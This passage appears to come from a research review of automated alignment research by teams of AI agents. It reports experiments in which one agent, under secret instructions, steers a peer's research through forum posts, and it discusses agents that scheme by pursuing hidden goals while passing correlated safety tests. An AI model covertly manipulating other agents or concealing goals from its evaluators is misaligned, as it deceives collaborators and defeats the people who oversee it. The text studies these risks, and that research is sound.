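Across the ten failures, the variety of a team's ideas did not correlate with its score. On average, teams reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of a run, while variety declined only slightly from start to finish. Variety may still help, since searches tend to make their easiest gains early and a comparison of ten runs on ten different problems could easily miss a moderate benefit.

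Restricting a team of agents to one family of methods can sharply reduce its progress. In an experiment on sycophancy, Chen and colleagues allowed one team to use only supervised fine-tuning, with any training data it could build within the usual rules. It tried more methods than the unrestricted team but closed at most 4.5% of the gap, compared with 26.4%. Permitting one extra technique, which trains the model to stay close to a frozen copy of itself, raised the figure to 18.7%. These were single runs, but the difference is large. The unrestricted agents had found better methods without anyone telling them to explore.

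In two further runs, the researchers tried to force novelty by having another model judge each proposal and letting the agents train only the ones it found sufficiently surprising. On the main score, the filtered run beat the ordinary one on sycophancy and matched it on power seeking. The researchers then tested the winning methods with Petri, an automated audit that simulates conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. In this audit, the novel method was much safer than the ordinary one on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. Pushing agents away from their usual methods can therefore produce something better, but the main score alone was not enough to tell which of these two methods was worth using.

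### Redirecting another agent through a forum

A shared forum lets agents influence one another as well as exchange results. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, rebuilt the weak-to-strong task for two agents, which took turns for up to 16 sessions. Both agents did research in good faith in the baseline runs, but in the other runs one had secret instructions to steer its peer from its starting direction towards a target direction, using only forum posts and without inventing facts. For example, a peer studying how to reweight training data might read posts that presented interpretability as the natural next step. A language model judged how far the peer's research had moved towards the target, and the researchers counted a move of at least halfway as a change of direction.

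Persuasion increased the rate of such changes by an average of 21 percentage points. The increase was 62 points when Claude Sonnet 4.6 played both roles. Persuasion by GPT-5.4 mini had little or no effect. The increase was statistically significant for 12 of the 23 pairs of models.

Posts can thus redirect another agent's research, and a starting direction does not reliably prevent this. But the baseline agents could also read each other's posts, so the 21 points measure what deliberate persuasion adds to ordinary sharing, not whether honest findings make a team converge. The server also returned stored scores instead of running new evaluations, which may have made it harder for the peer to learn whether its own direction was working.

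### Why sameness weakens safety evidence

A lack of variety causes a different problem when people use the agents' work to decide whether an AI system is safe. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) discusses a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to assess the next. It gives the example of ten research papers, each with evidence that a new agent is not scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). Ten independent papers would be very reassuring, but if all ten depend on the same doubtful assumption, they could all be wrong.

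A hypothetical example shows how much it matters whether the tests are independent. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the new agent is scheming, that a scheming agent would pass each of ten tests half the time, and that a harmless agent would always pass. If the tests are independent, a scheming agent passes all ten with probability 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, so ten passes reduce the probability of scheming from 20% to about 0.02%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the tests share a mistaken assumption that would let a scheming agent pass every one. A scheming agent then passes all ten with probability of about 0.10, and the same ten passes reduce the probability of scheming only to about 2.5%, roughly a hundred times the figure for independent tests.

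Bowkis and colleagues expect automated research to be more correlated than human research because agents share parameters, training data and training methods. A large volume of papers would also make these correlations harder to spot. Later work exposes such mistakes in many fields, but in alignment people might discover them only after deploying a dangerous system. Bowkis and colleagues argue for these risks but do not measure them, and they acknowledge that human researchers also share assumptions and biases.

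A standard statistical formula expresses the loss as a number of independent researchers. Let *n* agents estimate the same quantity, with errors of equal variance σ² and a correlation of *ρ* between every pair. The variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big[1+(n-1)\rho\big]$$

The average of *m* independent estimates has a variance of σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent agents that would be just as informative:

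$$m = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

For nine agents with a correlation of 0.5, this is 9/(1 + 8 × 0.5) = 1.8. Adding agents hardly helps, because the value cannot exceed 1/*ρ*, which is 2 here. A hundred agents would give a value of only 1.98. Reducing the correlation helps much more, since nine agents with a correlation of 0.1 give a value of 5.

The value of 0.5 is only an illustration, as neither AAR study measured the correlation between its agents' errors. That correlation can't be calculated from the entropy of the agents' method families, because agents using the same method can make unrelated coding mistakes, and agents using different methods can rely on the same faulty benchmark. The formula can also be too optimistic because, as Bowkis and colleagues note, groups of papers can depend on one another even when no two are correlated.

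Trying hundreds of methods did not protect the teams in the August study from the weakness of a single test. Chen and colleagues ran three larger teams on jailbreaks and scored each team on one benchmark. The teams proposed 1,188 methods in total, and each team made progress on its own benchmark. But when the researchers tested each team's best method on three refusal benchmarks that the team had not used, the average change was close to zero.

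### When one good method is enough

Lack of variety matters much less when a problem needs only one good method. If success can be tested reliably, a team that crowds into one successful family of methods loses only the chance of finding something better. The August agents mostly worked within one approach per failure, yet for all ten failures the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. In April, crowding seems to have done more harm, since the team without directions finished with a PGR about 0.3 lower.

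This reply applies to finding a method, not to establishing that the method is safe to rely on. Even if all the agents converge on one method, people can check it with other models, other data and tests that the agents did not design. The trial on Claude Sonnet 4 was such a check, and it found no measurable benefit.
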